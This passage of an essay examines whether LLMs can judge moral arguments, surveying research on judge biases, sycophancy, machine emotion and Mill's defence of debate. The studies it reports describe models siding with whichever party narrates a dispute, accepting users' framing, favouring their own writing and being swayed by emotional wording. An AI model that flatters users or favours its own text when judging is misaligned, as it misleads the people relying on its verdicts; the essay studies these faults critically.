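GPT-3.5 favoured the last speaker even when doing so didn't improve its accuracy. Liu and colleagues built a balanced set of debates in which the last speaker won exactly half. With the sides labelled A and B, GPT-3.5 chose the side in favour of the motion in 61% of debates when that side spoke last and in 33% when its opponent did. On the original debates, this bias would have made a judge more accurate. When the researchers asked for the loser instead of the winner, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 38%, worse than chance, while GPT-4's was still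 81%.

These models are now old, and *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) tested later ones on more than 600 debate speeches that many people had rated. The strongest models often ranked the speeches much as people did but gave them systematically lower scores. The lower scores would matter to someone judging whether a speaker had made an adequate case, but not to someone choosing between two speakers.

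### Training a model to argue well

If good arguments lead to good judgements, training a model to argue better should also make it judge better. In October 2026, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea on Gemma-4 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop or phone. They trained it on the 156 dilemmas they had taken from novels such as *Les Misérables* and checked with a logic solver.

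The model wrote arguments about each dilemma from five ethical theories, such as Kant's or utilitarianism, for a total of 780 tasks. It wrote eight arguments per task and compared them in pairs. If the verdict changed when the order of the two arguments was swapped, the pair counted as a tie. Arguments earned a higher reward for winning more comparisons, minus a penalty for being longer than the others, and training made the model more likely to write arguments like the ones with high rewards. The same model wrote and judged the arguments, so training changed how it did both.

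To test whether the model was fit to judge arguments, the researchers gave it 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated, on 15 general debate topics. They also tested a larger model, Gemma-4 31B, which they had not used in the training.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the same argument in both orders | 66.5% | 89.3% |
| Agreed with people on those pairs | 78.5% | 80.4% |
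| Agreed with people where their ratings were close | 55.0% | 57.1% |
| Agreed with people where their ratings were far apart | 93.3% | 95.0% |

The agreement figures leave out every pair on which a model called a tie or contradicted itself. Across all pairs, the small model picked people's favourite in both orders only about 52% of the time, and the large one about 72%. Because results on the close pairs were near chance, the test provides little evidence about the arguments on which a judge would be most useful. Those results aren't necessarily a fault, since people hardly preferred either argument. On a separate set of arguments, the large model agreed with each of three experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

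De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then compared the small model before and after training, using moral questions that it had not seen:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gave hedged or vague advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with the narrator whichever party told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of the situation | 5.2% | 7.5% |
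| Picked the accepted moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and less sensitive to order, as the first two rows show, but the other results don't show that it became a better judge. It sided with the narrator about as often as before, accepted more of what users took for granted, and understood fables slightly less well. It also wrote "must" and "should" more often and "because" and "though" less often, so readers got firmer conclusions with fewer reasons and concessions.

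The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict will use the most readily available premise, which is the one in the user's question. They have not tested this explanation directly, but another result fits it. Instead of training the original model, they gave it four worked examples chosen to discourage order effects and siding with the user. Order flips on the ambiguous dilemmas fell to 2.1% and siding with the narrator fell to 26.8%, but acceptance of the user's framing rose to 29.0%.

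Training also made the model a less consistent judge of arguments, even though it became more consistent on dilemmas. Swapping the order of the two arguments reversed its preference in 29.9% of the human-rated pairs before training and 38.5% afterwards.

These results come from one small model, and rewarding good arguments might still improve the judgement of the leading models of 2026, which are far larger. The researchers trained the small model once in each of three ways, and the two variants (one with invented dilemmas, the other also training the model's private reasoning) showed the same split between consistency and the other measures. None of the three used an independent or stronger judge, so the problem may be that a weak model marked its own work. No person evaluated the arguments it wrote. The framing figures depend heavily on which model scores the replies. The small model scored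 its own, and when the large model rescored them, it found that 54.3% accepted the user's framing before training and 58.6% after, which matches the small model's scores only in showing a rise.

### Siding with whoever tells the story

The test of siding with the narrator comes from Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, who study sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user or accept the user's description of a case. They took 1,591 conflicts from a Reddit forum on which people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In each conflict, the forum had cleared the narrator. An LLM then retold the story from the other party's point of view. If a model's verdict on the original story is s(p) and its verdict on the retold one is s(p′), with 1 for "not at fault" and 0 for "at fault", the sycophancy score is the average over all the pairs of

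s(p) × s(p′)

so a pair counts only if the model clears both narrators. Across eleven models, the average was 48%.

This test doesn't require agreement about who was right, but a model that blames every narrator would score zero, so a low score doesn't prove good judgement. Some of the answers that raise a model's score may also be reasonable. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that her mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the other version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to take a much-needed evening with colleagues. A reader might think neither did anything terrible, but the models could only answer "at fault" or "not at fault". Cheng and colleagues say that people would take one side or the other. That may be true of someone who knows both accounts, but two people who each heard only one might well sympathise with the narrator they heard.

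Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test on 1,000 of these pairs with newer models. They tested each model both through the direct connection for programmers, which most researchers use for testing, and through the app or website that the public uses.

| Cleared both narrators | Direct connection | Public app |
|---|---|---|
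| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Three of the four models sided with narrators much more often in the public app, so a laboratory test can make a model look fairer than it is in use. Companies often add instructions to their apps that ask for warmth and support. These instructions might explain the increase, but Klem and Peters could not tell whether they did. DeepSeek sided with narrators less often in the app, by an even larger margin. At least three of the models ran with little or no reasoning, and more reasoning might reduce this sycophancy. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) found less of it in DeepSeek R1, which reasons before answering, but this is weak evidence because the study was a five-week student project.

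Measuring subtler forms of sycophancy is harder because another LLM has to read and score the replies. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o and found that its scores agreed well with people's. Klem and Peters used the same scorer and found only weak agreement. It marked 53% of a sample of replies as accepting the user's framing, while two human readers marked 31% and 36%. The figures for clearing both narrators don't have this problem because they come from counting one-word verdicts.

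A judge hears both sides of an argument, so it has less reason to favour the person telling the story than an adviser that hears only one side. But in practice, one of the parties often types the question and describes the other's position. Cheng and colleagues tried several remedies, with mixed results. One was to rewrite questions in the third person so that the wording did not reveal which party was asking.

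### Preferences for a style and for one's own text

Two arguments may differ in ways that have nothing to do with their quality. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compares how much several such differences influenced five LLMs judging general answers. The order of the answers hardly mattered, with a bias of at most 0.04, but the bias from style ranged from 0.10 to 0.76. Three of the judges preferred longer answers, Claude preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o had almost no preference. When one answer in a pair had been cut off partway, the judges picked the complete one 88% to 100% of the time. This test doesn't depend on raters' taste, because researchers know which answer is defective. They could test judges of moral arguments the same way by removing a premise that the conclusion needs.

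Running each pair in both orders and combining the results made three of the five judges perform worse on a set of deliberately misleading pairs.

LLM judges may also prefer their own text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight LLMs ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. Every model favoured its own answers, even the models whose answers ranked among the weakest. Neither the quality of the answers nor their position explained this preference, and it did not depend on the judges knowing who had written each answer. An earlier comparison, *UDA* (2025), found a more varied pattern on general questions, with models' ratings of their own answers ranging from 38% below other judges' ratings to 90% above them.

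None of these studies compared moral arguments, so the size of the effect there is unknown. If it is similar, it undermines the claim that a machine has no stake in a dispute. Suppose one party to a dispute writes her own case and the other has a chatbot write his. If the same chatbot then judges between them, it may favour his case because it reads like its own writing. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues recognise the same danger in their training method, since a model that grades its own arguments may come to reward whatever sounds familiar.

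### When people prefer the machine's explanation

People sometimes prefer machine-written arguments too. In *Attributions Toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni and colleagues (2024) showed 299 American adults pairs of explanations of why an act was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4 wrote one explanation in each pair and a person wrote the other. Without knowing this, the participants rated GPT-4's explanations higher on nearly every measure, including how virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy they seemed. Once told that a computer had written one explanation in each pair, participants identified it more often than chance, possibly because it seemed better.

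The human explanations in that experiment came from students, who may not have tried very hard. *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (Dillion and colleagues, 2025) made a tougher comparison, between advice from GPT-4o and advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

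These ratings are good evidence that LLMs can write moral explanations that people respect, and that this respect doesn't depend on believing machines are impartial. They are weaker evidence that the explanations are sound. Raters can notice an irrelevant premise or an unanswered objection, but they are also impressed by clarity, tone and order, which LLMs are very good at. The participants judged the finished text, and a model can write an equally polished explanation for the opposite verdict. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues warn that their own training method could produce persuasive rationalisations for a conclusion chosen in advance.

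Flattery is less of a worry in these two experiments than in ordinary use. The participants were reading about other people's problems, so any flattery in the advice was not aimed at them, whereas ordinary users rate advice about themselves. Cheng and colleagues examined human preference datasets that developers use to train LLMs and found that they rewarded sycophantic answers. A developer who trained a moral adviser on its users' ratings could therefore end up with one that people trusted more because it agreed with them more often.

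## Does moral judgement need feeling and understanding?

The Americans who rated GPT-4o's advice above a newspaper ethicist's were judging a text, and nothing in the text could tell them whether its author had ever grieved or lost a friend. Machine ethicists who appeal to human bias count a lack of feeling as an advantage, since emotion is one of the distortions they want to remove. Their critics think that a judge without feelings is missing evidence, much as a colour-blind judge would be at a flower show. One can state the objection like this:

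1. To weigh a moral premise, a judge has to grasp how bad such things as suffering, betrayal and remorse are.
2. Nobody can grasp this without having feelings.
3. AI systems have no feelings.
4. Therefore, AI systems cannot weigh moral premises.

A judge of Singer's argument who had never felt hunger or fear could repeat that starvation is bad, because everyone says so. But she would have little basis for deciding how much of their own comfort people should give up to prevent it. Nobody can prove premise 3, but there is little evidence against it. Most of the dispute is about premise 2.

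### Understanding pain

One version of the objection comes from David Hume, who held that people need sentiments as well as beliefs to move them to act morally. *Moral zombies* (Véliz 2021) develops it with a thought experiment about zombies, which in the philosophy of mind are imaginary creatures that behave exactly like people but have no experiences. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it moved for the reason the woman gave, since it has never felt pain, and she thinks algorithms are in the same position. On her view, values are at most "items on a list" for a system that feels nothing, perhaps with a number for how much each one weighs. The weights in Gips's formula fit this description.

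Feelings also give people information. Someone considering an action imagines the pain it might cause and flinches, or imagines a friend's pleasure and smiles. A programmer can replace this with a proxy, such as a rule against making people cry. But vaccinating children makes them cry, and however many exceptions the programmer adds, there will be a case she didn't foresee. This problem is serious for programs with written rules but less so for LLMs, which don't work from a short list of signs of suffering and are very unlikely to conclude that a nurse wronged a child who cried during a vaccination.

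Véliz accepts that people can understand pains they have never had. A man can sympathise with a woman in labour because he has felt other pains and because women have told him what childbirth is like. A machine would have only the women's reports. Experiments would be needed to show how much worse this would make its judgements, but premise 2 simply assumes that they would be hopelessly worse.

Her own empirical evidence is about psychopaths, who may be highly intelligent and able to discuss moral arguments but feel no remorse or sympathy. She concludes that intelligence doesn't guarantee moral agency, which seems right. But if psychopaths can follow a moral argument and remain unmoved by it, they may lack concern more than they lack knowledge.

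Véliz's main conclusion is about responsibility. She worries that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who design and use them will escape blame. That is a good reason not to blame algorithms, but an algorithm that can't be responsible for its moral judgements might still get them right.

*Artificial Persons* (2026) disputes a different part of Véliz's view, her claim that having a conception of the good requires a feel for pleasure and satisfaction. The paper argues that the two moral powers in a political conception of the person (in Rawls's work, a sense of justice and a conception of the good) do not require the capacity to feel. One reason is that a political conception should not depend on any contested theory of the mind. If the argument succeeds, it bears on whether a machine could have the standing of a citizen, but it would not show that the machine's moral judgement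 was any good.

### Adam and the app

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, objects on other grounds. He imagines a man, Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. If they don't, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher who in practice has often favoured his own family, and he has left no instructions. Adam loves him and can't decide. A friend tells Adam about an app that very accurately reproduces the advice a panel of ethicists would give. Adam does what it suggests and sleeps well, sure that he did the right thing.

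Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to calculate the cost of a mortgage, and Charles, who lets an engineer decide how to fix his car. Brian and Charles have acted sensibly, but Adam seems shallow. Sparrow thinks this is because a moral problem belongs to the person who faces it. Anyone could do Brian's calculation, but only Adam can make his decision. If he later feels remorse, it will be about what he did, not the app's reasoning.

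Sparrow thinks ethical questions, including Adam's, have right and wrong answers, but that the value of advice about them depends on who gives it. Someone who has faced a similar decision can show Adam what is at stake, and her life gives weight to words that would be banal on a tea towel. A machine has no such life, and no face or voice to show us whether it is serious or glib, so Sparrow thinks it can advise Adam only as a book can.

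In *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, Gogoshin (2023) replies by changing the story. In her version, Adam has already thought hard without reaching a decision, and time is running out. He considers tossing a coin, but that seems flippant. Adam knows his father better than anyone else does, so he turns to whoever knows Adam best. This is Hal, an AI system that has observed him for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Adam asks Hal what he should do in light of his own values and his father's, and accepts that he will have to live with the decision. Gogoshin expects that readers won't criticise him. She adds that he would still be responsible if his adviser were human, and that even a message on a tea towel might be worth taking seriously.

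The two Adams choose different software, but they also treat the decision differently. Sparrow's Adam hands it over and stops thinking about it, while Gogoshin's Adam still treats it as his own. Sparrow's Adam would look equally shallow if he had telephoned a panel of human ethicists, followed their advice and slept just as soundly. So the example seems to show that Adam uses advice badly, not that he should have taken it from a person.

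This reply doesn't answer Sparrow's point about authority. A woman who once agreed to end her mother's treatment can tell Adam what she has regretted since, and no machine can truthfully claim such experience. It can pass on what many such people have written, however, and informed readers seem to value the result. In a pilot study for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, business students and ethics experts, including academics and clergy, found LLMs' ethical advice as valuable as a human expert's. Sparrow could answer that they were rating theoretical advice, which he agrees can come from anyone.

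Gogoshin doesn't claim to have shown that Hal is a moral agent. Hal need not have values of its own, and at best it helps Adam act on his.

### The artificial moral adviser

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, had already proposed software with this limited aim. Their adviser resembles Firth's ideal observer in having no interests or emotions and in being consistent, but it takes its moral criteria from the user. They start from everyday failures. Someone who wants to recycle a cup may not know what it is made of or what happens to the contents of a particular bin, so she falls short of her own standard. The software would help her in four steps:

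1. It takes in her values. She can state them, or choose a ready-made version, such as a Catholic or a utilitarian one that experts have programmed. If she has no theory, it asks what she considers right in various situations and works out a set of rules from her answers.
2. It gathers the facts that those values make relevant. For someone who cares about animals, these might include how a restaurant's suppliers raise their livestock.
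3. It compares the options, calculating their likely consequences where she cares about consequences. It recommends the one that fits her values best and can rank the others.
4. It asks her questions when she has to choose. It may suggest a criterion she hadn't considered, such as fair pay for the restaurant's staff, and it remembers her answer.

She then decides whether to follow the advice. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* notes that present LLMs would not meet the consistency requirement, since both their verdicts and their reasons can change when a dilemma is repeated.

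Giubilini and Savulescu answer the emotion objection by asking what emotions do for moral judgement. Two functions of emotion are to save effort, by standing in for calculations that people have no time to make, and to draw attention to what matters. Disgust, for instance, can alert people to antisocial behaviour. But people who are easily disgusted are also more likely to condemn homosexuality, although their disgust need not respond to anything morally relevant. The adviser could perform both functions without the prejudice, because it would do the calculation itself and point out whatever matters by the user's own standards.

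Giubilini and Savulescu concede more about the remaining functions of emotion. If Hume is right that judging something wrong involves disapproving of it, the user needs emotions to endorse the advice, and the software can't supply them. Emotions also motivate people. Some patients with brain damage know how they ought to behave but don't do it, because they no longer feel sympathy, shame or guilt. Here the two suggest only indirect help, such as sensors that warn a user when low blood sugar may be making her aggressive.

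Their argument works for emotions that stand in for something a machine can calculate. Fear of an outcome, for example, makes people overestimate its probability, and a good statistical estimate would serve them better. But Adam's love for his father is one of the reasons the decision matters to him, not a shortcut for a calculation he is too slow to do. An adviser that left out that love would be answering a different question from the one Adam faces.

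### One patient, two users

The adviser gives only conditional advice. Giubilini and Savulescu write that its advice always amounts to "if *these* are your principles", then you ought to do this.

Suppose Tom and Ruth each have a father in Zack's condition. If treatment continues, the father will live ten years at half the normal quality of life, which counts as 5 healthy years. If it stops, three strangers will each gain 20 healthy years, or 60 in all. Tom has told his adviser that every healthy year counts equally, whoever lives it. Ruth has told her adviser that a child must never let a parent die to benefit strangers.

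| | Tom's adviser | Ruth's adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 5 healthy years against 60 | 5 healthy years against 60 |
| Principle | Every healthy year counts equally | Never let a parent die to benefit strangers |
| Advice | Stop treatment | Continue treatment |

Tom and Ruth disagree about what a person in their position ought to do, but their advisers don't contradict each other, because it can be true both that someone with Tom's principle should stop and that someone with Ruth's should continue. The software applies values impartially, since it would treat any user with the same principle the same way, but it doesn't establish which principle is right.

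A third user, Nina, is somewhere in between. She counts each of her father's years k times as heavily as a stranger's, so she should continue treatment if 5k is more than 60, or k is more than 12. Like Gips's robot, the adviser can do the arithmetic but can't determine what the weight should be. It can prompt Nina to state how many years of strangers' lives she would give up for one of his, but she will have to answer partly by consulting her feelings about him. The design therefore moves emotion to the stage at which users enter their values, rather than removing it from the judgement.

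Giubilini and Savulescu would also have experts install basic moral filters in the adviser to stop it from helping psychopaths. A filter might, for example, prevent it from advising anyone to kill. Somebody would then have to decide, for every user, whether stopping treatment counts as killing, which philosophers have argued about for decades. If it does, Tom gets no advice, and if it doesn't, his adviser tells him to let his father die.

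Giubilini and Savulescu reject relativism and hope the adviser will improve people's principles over time. A utilitarian user might learn that she ought to give half her income to charity. She could give that much, compromise on a third, or decide that utilitarianism asks too much and abandon it. Giubilini and Savulescu see this kind of reflection as a benefit, and it may well be, but the adviser can't tell her which of the three responses would be an improvement.

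### Values that change

Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, use moral psychology to criticise the design's assumption that users have a stable set of values, which they can state in advance and the software can then protect from bias. They argue that people largely construct their values while making choices. On the account they favour, one mental system attaches learned values directly to kinds of action, while another estimates the outcomes of actions. The influence of each varies with time, experience and the task, so there is no bias-free moment at which a person can enter her true values. Nina might give her father's years a weight of 5 one month and 20 the next, when she is at his bedside.

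Some of these changes are improvements. Liu, Moore and colleagues mention people whose values shifted when they watched the video of George Floyd's murder. An adviser that one of them had set up beforehand would have kept applying her old values. But people would disown other changes. If Nina's answer depends on whether a question is worded in terms of saving years or losing them, she would probably want to know, and software could show her by asking it both ways.

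Their other main criticism, which is harder to answer, is that accepting or rejecting advice is itself a moral judgement, so the biases that the adviser was meant to correct will affect it. People will follow the recommendations that suit them and dismiss the rest. If the software also learns from what they accept, it will turn into "self-reinforcing cheerleading". Cheng and colleagues' later findings about the preference data that developers use to train LLMs support this prediction.

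Liu, Moore and colleagues add that users can recognise good moral advice only if they already know what good advice is, in which case they hardly need it. That goes too far. Someone who can't solve a crossword clue may still see that the answer is right when told it. Similarly, a user may overlook a consideration but see that it matters once the adviser mentions it.

These criticisms matter most in cases like Nina's and hardly affect the recycling bin case, where the user knows what she wants and lacks only facts. Liu, Moore and colleagues think a narrower adviser for doctors might be feasible, since medicine already has widely shared principles and trained ethicists. This is roughly the setting Anderson and Anderson chose. But Liu, Moore and colleagues also warn that IBM's Watson, which Giubilini and Savulescu had cited as software that could help doctors make clinical decisions, went on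 to recommend unsafe cancer treatments. Watson assessed treatments only by how long patients would survive without disease, so it left out what else the patients valued.

In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024), Giubilini and Savulescu accept that their earlier proposal treated values as static. They now suggest an LLM trained on a person's writings, conversations and behaviour, which would infer her values and track them as they change. In their example, Alex cares about her family but has a demanding new job. The system detects that she is visiting home less often, suggests a video call, and asks whether she means to put her career first. They acknowledge that nobody has tested such a system for moral guidance. If it worked, it would show Alex what her conduct suggests she values, but not whether she was neglecting her parents or rightly making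 a life of her own. Zack's conduct contradicted the morality he preached, so the system would find two sets of values, and someone would have to choose between them.

### Having feelings and representing them

Premise 2 combines two requirements. It might mean that a judge must have feelings itself, or only that it must represent other people's feelings accurately, including how much they matter to those people. Some people are born unable to feel physical pain. One of them could become a nurse, learn from patients which injuries hurt most, and decide sensibly who needs morphine first. She would still know fear and grief, so her case differs from a machine's, but she could weigh a harm she had never felt by relying on people who had.

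LLMs do represent emotions in some sense. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) examines a report by researchers at Anthropic, who found 171 internal representations of emotion concepts, such as frustration and desperation, in the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. These representations respond to the emotional tone of a conversation and influence what the model writes. The researchers don't claim that Claude feels anything, and the paper notes that the representations do not reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in living things. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that a model may represent fear as belonging to a fictional character or to the user, and that it could have learned how fear, anger and shame relate from human writing without feeling any of them. These are reasons to doubt that the model is afraid, but not reasons to reject it as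 a judge if judging only requires it to represent other people's fear.

LLMs may not give feelings the right influence on their verdicts. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added phrases such as "Feeling joy" or "Feeling remorse" to short descriptions of actions, like buying a puppy from a breeder. Seven models rated how acceptable each action was, from 1 to 7. On 4,678 controversial situations, positive emotions raised the ratings of the most sensitive model, Qwen-3-8B, by 1.21 points on average, and negative emotions lowered them by 1.15. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were much less sensitive. People who judged the same kind of material showed no such systematic shift.

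Some influence may be legitimate, because a person's remorse tells us something about her character, and remorse did raise the ratings, unlike most negative emotions. But that can't justify the models' results on a second set of cases, which compared reasonable claims, such as expecting a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is our anniversary, with unreasonable ones, such as expecting him to pay because I cheated on him. When Saim and Jiang added the same emotion to both kinds, the models rated the unreasonable claims higher in up to 20% of cases. So a machine that feels nothing can still be swayed by emotional words, and some models are swayed more than people are.

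Véliz and Sparrow give good reasons to think that a machine can't feel remorse, bear responsibility or relieve Adam of the decision. But neither shows that a judge needs feelings to reach a correct verdict. Their arguments support a weaker premise, that somebody must have feelings. If nobody did, Tom and Ruth would have no values to enter, and a model would have no feelings to represent.

On this weaker premise, a machine's judgement should be least reliable where it has few reports to learn from, such as when a harm is new or the people suffering it are too young or too ill to describe it. A person can at least imagine being in their place, though she may imagine it wrongly. Researchers could measure the difference by asking people who have suffered two harms which was worse, then testing whether a model or people who have suffered neither can better predict their answers.

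## What do charitable debate and persuasion give that a verdict cannot?

Suppose a model could predict better than most people which of two harms is worse for those who suffer it, and suppose its moral verdicts were right more often than ours. Some philosophers would still object if people accepted those verdicts instead of arguing with one another. They make three claims for debate:

1. Debate exposes errors that a judge working alone would miss.
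2. Debate helps people understand why something is right or wrong, while a verdict only tells them that it is.
3. Persuading someone with reasons respects her as a person who can reason.

A sufficiently accurate machine would weaken the claim about errors, because on that claim, debate is valuable only for the answers it leads to. The claims about understanding and respect could hold even if the machine never made a mistake.

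### Mill on correcting mistakes

Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), asks why people's opinions and conduct are no worse than they are. He doesn't credit human intelligence, since most eminent people of every past generation held opinions that we now know to be wrong. He credits people's ability to correct their mistakes through discussion and experience. Experience isn't enough by itself, because people have to argue about what it shows. His argument, applied to verdicts, goes roughly like this:

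1. Any judge, however wise, may be wrong.
2. We have good reason to rely on a judgement only if people have been free to challenge it and it has survived their challenges.
3. Nobody has been free to challenge a verdict that closes the discussion.
4. Therefore, we have no good reason to rely on such a verdict.

Premise 2 is too strong as a general rule. We rely on a thermometer without debating it, because we can check it against other thermometers. Mill himself makes an exception for mathematics, where he thinks all the argument is on one side. On moral questions, he says, three-quarters of the case for a disputed opinion is showing why what seems to support rival opinions is misleading. We also have no instrument to check a moral verdict against, so the premise is much more plausible for ethics than for temperature.

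The argument counts against a machine whose verdicts nobody may contest, but not against one that joins the discussion. A model can give its reasons and list objections to them faster than any human opponent, but Mill would not accept the list as a substitute for the opponent. He insists that we hear arguments from people who believe them and "defend them in earnest", because a teacher who means to refute a view won't do it justice. He adds, though, that where an important truth has no opponents, we should imagine some and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could invent. A machine could do that well for a view that nobody nearby holds.

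Mill expects debate to benefit the "calmer and more disinterested bystander" who hears both sides, rather than to convert the debaters. He concedes that free discussion often makes partisans worse, since they reject a truth more violently when an opponent states it. So it isn't evidence against him when two people end an argument as far apart as they began. But his defence of debate does need an audience that listens to both sides, and a person asking a chatbot for advice in private has no such audience.

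### Charity and the two readings of Singer

Mill thought the gravest offences in argument include suppressing facts and misrepresenting the other side's opinion, and he noticed that people do both all the time in good faith. The principle of charity guards against this. The philosopher Neil Wilson named it in 1959. His rule was that we should take a name to mean the person who would make the largest number of the speaker's statements true. W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson extended the principle to the interpretation of whole languages. If a translation implies that people believe obvious absurdities, the translator has probably made a mistake. In the study of arguments, the principle is that one should read an argument in its most reasonable form before judging it.

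Under Singer's strong principle, we must prevent something bad unless doing so means sacrificing something of comparable moral importance. Under his weaker, moderate principle, sacrificing anything morally significant is enough to excuse us. Suppose a teacher has already stopped buying clothes she doesn't need. Her next £100 could pay for her daughter's piano lessons or keep a refugee alive.

| | New clothes | Piano lessons |
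|---|---|---|
| Strong principle | Give the money | Give the money |
| Moderate principle | Give the money | Keep the money, if the lessons matter morally |

A critic might say that a morality that forbids piano lessons is too demanding. If she is right, the strong principle is false, but her objection doesn't apply to the moderate one. The moderate principle still requires the teacher to give away the money for the clothes, so Singer's conclusion still holds. He thought even this version would slow down the consumer society and perhaps end it.

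A true counterexample to the moderate principle, by contrast, would refute both. Whenever the moderate principle requires a sacrifice, the strong one does too, because something with no moral significance can't be comparable in importance to a death. A critic who wants to defeat Singer's conclusion should attack the moderate version, and one who attacks only the strong version should say so.

A charitable reader of Singer reports both the strong and the moderate principle, and says which one her objection concerns. Singer saw no good reason to prefer the moderate principle to the strong one, so a summary that presented only the moderate one as his view would misrepresent him, even if it made him seem more reasonable to some readers.

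Someone can also be charitable to an argument without agreeing with it. She can state Singer's case so well that he would thank her for it, and then explain why she rejects it. Charity doesn't require accepting a speaker's description of a case either. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to make his selfish sister pay her share of their father's care. A charitable reply would take seriously his reasons for thinking that the costs should be shared. But a reply that also assumed the sister was selfish would be uncharitable to her, since she may have reasons he left out. The sycophancy researchers measure in LLMs can look like charity because it is generous to the person asking, but charity is owed to everyone whose position is under discussion.

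### Would its holders recognise the view?

LLMs can play devil's advocate for almost any position, but the people who hold that position may not accept even a fluent statement of it. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed an "ideological Turing test," which a person passes if judges can't tell her statement of an opponent's view from a sincere one.

Two recent tests of LLMs come close to this, but neither asked people who held the views in question whether the model had represented those views correctly. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness that gave models paired requests from opposite sides of a dispute and compared how fully they engaged with each side. One of Anthropic's own Claude models graded the responses. Ryu and colleagues' test of faithful reconstruction also relied mainly on an LLM to judge the results.

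Researchers could easily run a better test. They could ask fifty people who reject Singer's principle to write down why, mix in fifty statements by a model, and ask other people who reject it to pick out the model's. The model would pass if these judges did no better than chance. The researchers should also ask each participant whether any of the model's statements gave her own reason. A model might pass by plausibly blending the usual objections to Singer while leaving out a particular critic's reason, such as a promise to support her brother.

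### Why people reason better in company

Mill relied on history and common sense for his claim that discussion corrects errors. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have since offered a psychological explanation. They argue that reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people, and that this explains why it seems to work so badly when someone reasons alone. People produce lazy, one-sided arguments for what they already think, because a listener will supply the objections. They judge other people's arguments more strictly, because accepting a bad one could harm them.

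In a 2016 experiment, Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues asked people to solve reasoning problems and explain their answers. Later they showed the participants some of their own explanations as if someone else had written them. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected their own arguments, and they were more likely to reject bad ones.

In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil tested students on a well-known puzzle, some alone and others in groups of five or six. In the usual version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose the cards you must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, but most people choose E and 4, or E alone. Only 9% of the students who worked alone got it right, compared with 75% of the groups.

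The discussion must have helped some of these groups find an answer that none of their members would have found alone, because too few groups would have included someone who could solve the puzzle without help. If each member had a 9% chance of solving it, a group of five would have a 38% chance (1 − 0.91⁵) of including at least one solver, and a group of six would have a 43% chance, both well below 75%.

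This supports Mill only up to a point, since the card puzzle resembles his exception for mathematics. Someone who sees why 7 matters can prove it to the others, but nobody can prove that piano lessons are morally significant. Discussion can still expose a false factual premise in a moral argument, or show someone that she rejects in one case what she accepted in another. It does little to correct an assumption that the whole group shares. Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts this, because people who agree have no reason to look for one another's mistakes and mostly give each other more arguments for the same side.

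### Eloquence and status

Defenders of machine verdicts can reply that eloquent and well-connected people win arguments whether or not they are right. Mill's own examples support this reply. Socrates defended himself at his trial, and Mill believes the court honestly found him guilty. Mill also observes that people who attack a prevailing opinion get a hearing only by being carefully moderate, while its defenders can be as abusive as they like. Someone who is shy, poor or speaking a second language may have the best objection but be unable to get anyone to take it seriously.

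This is a strong objection to trusting whoever wins a particular debate. It is weaker as an argument for machines, because LLM judges also respond to style and length, and the person with the better education may well write the better prompt. An open debate also lets people return to the question, which a final verdict does not. The Athenians' mistake about Socrates is well known because later generations were free to call it a mistake, though they did so too late to save him.

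### Knowing that and understanding why

Mill thought debate was valuable even when everyone already had the right answer. Without it, he wrote, a true opinion becomes "a dead dogma, not a living truth". People first forget the reasons for the opinion, then much of its meaning. His example was the Christians of his day, who sincerely believed that the poor are blessed and that one should give away one's coat, but did not expect to have to act on these beliefs.

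Philosophers today discuss a related problem called moral testimony, in which a person accepts someone's word that an act is right or wrong without grasping the reasons. Alison Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has begun to see that it raises moral questions. She asks a friend she knows is reliable. The friend says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it without further thought. Most people wouldn't find this odd if she had asked whether the meat was safe to eat.

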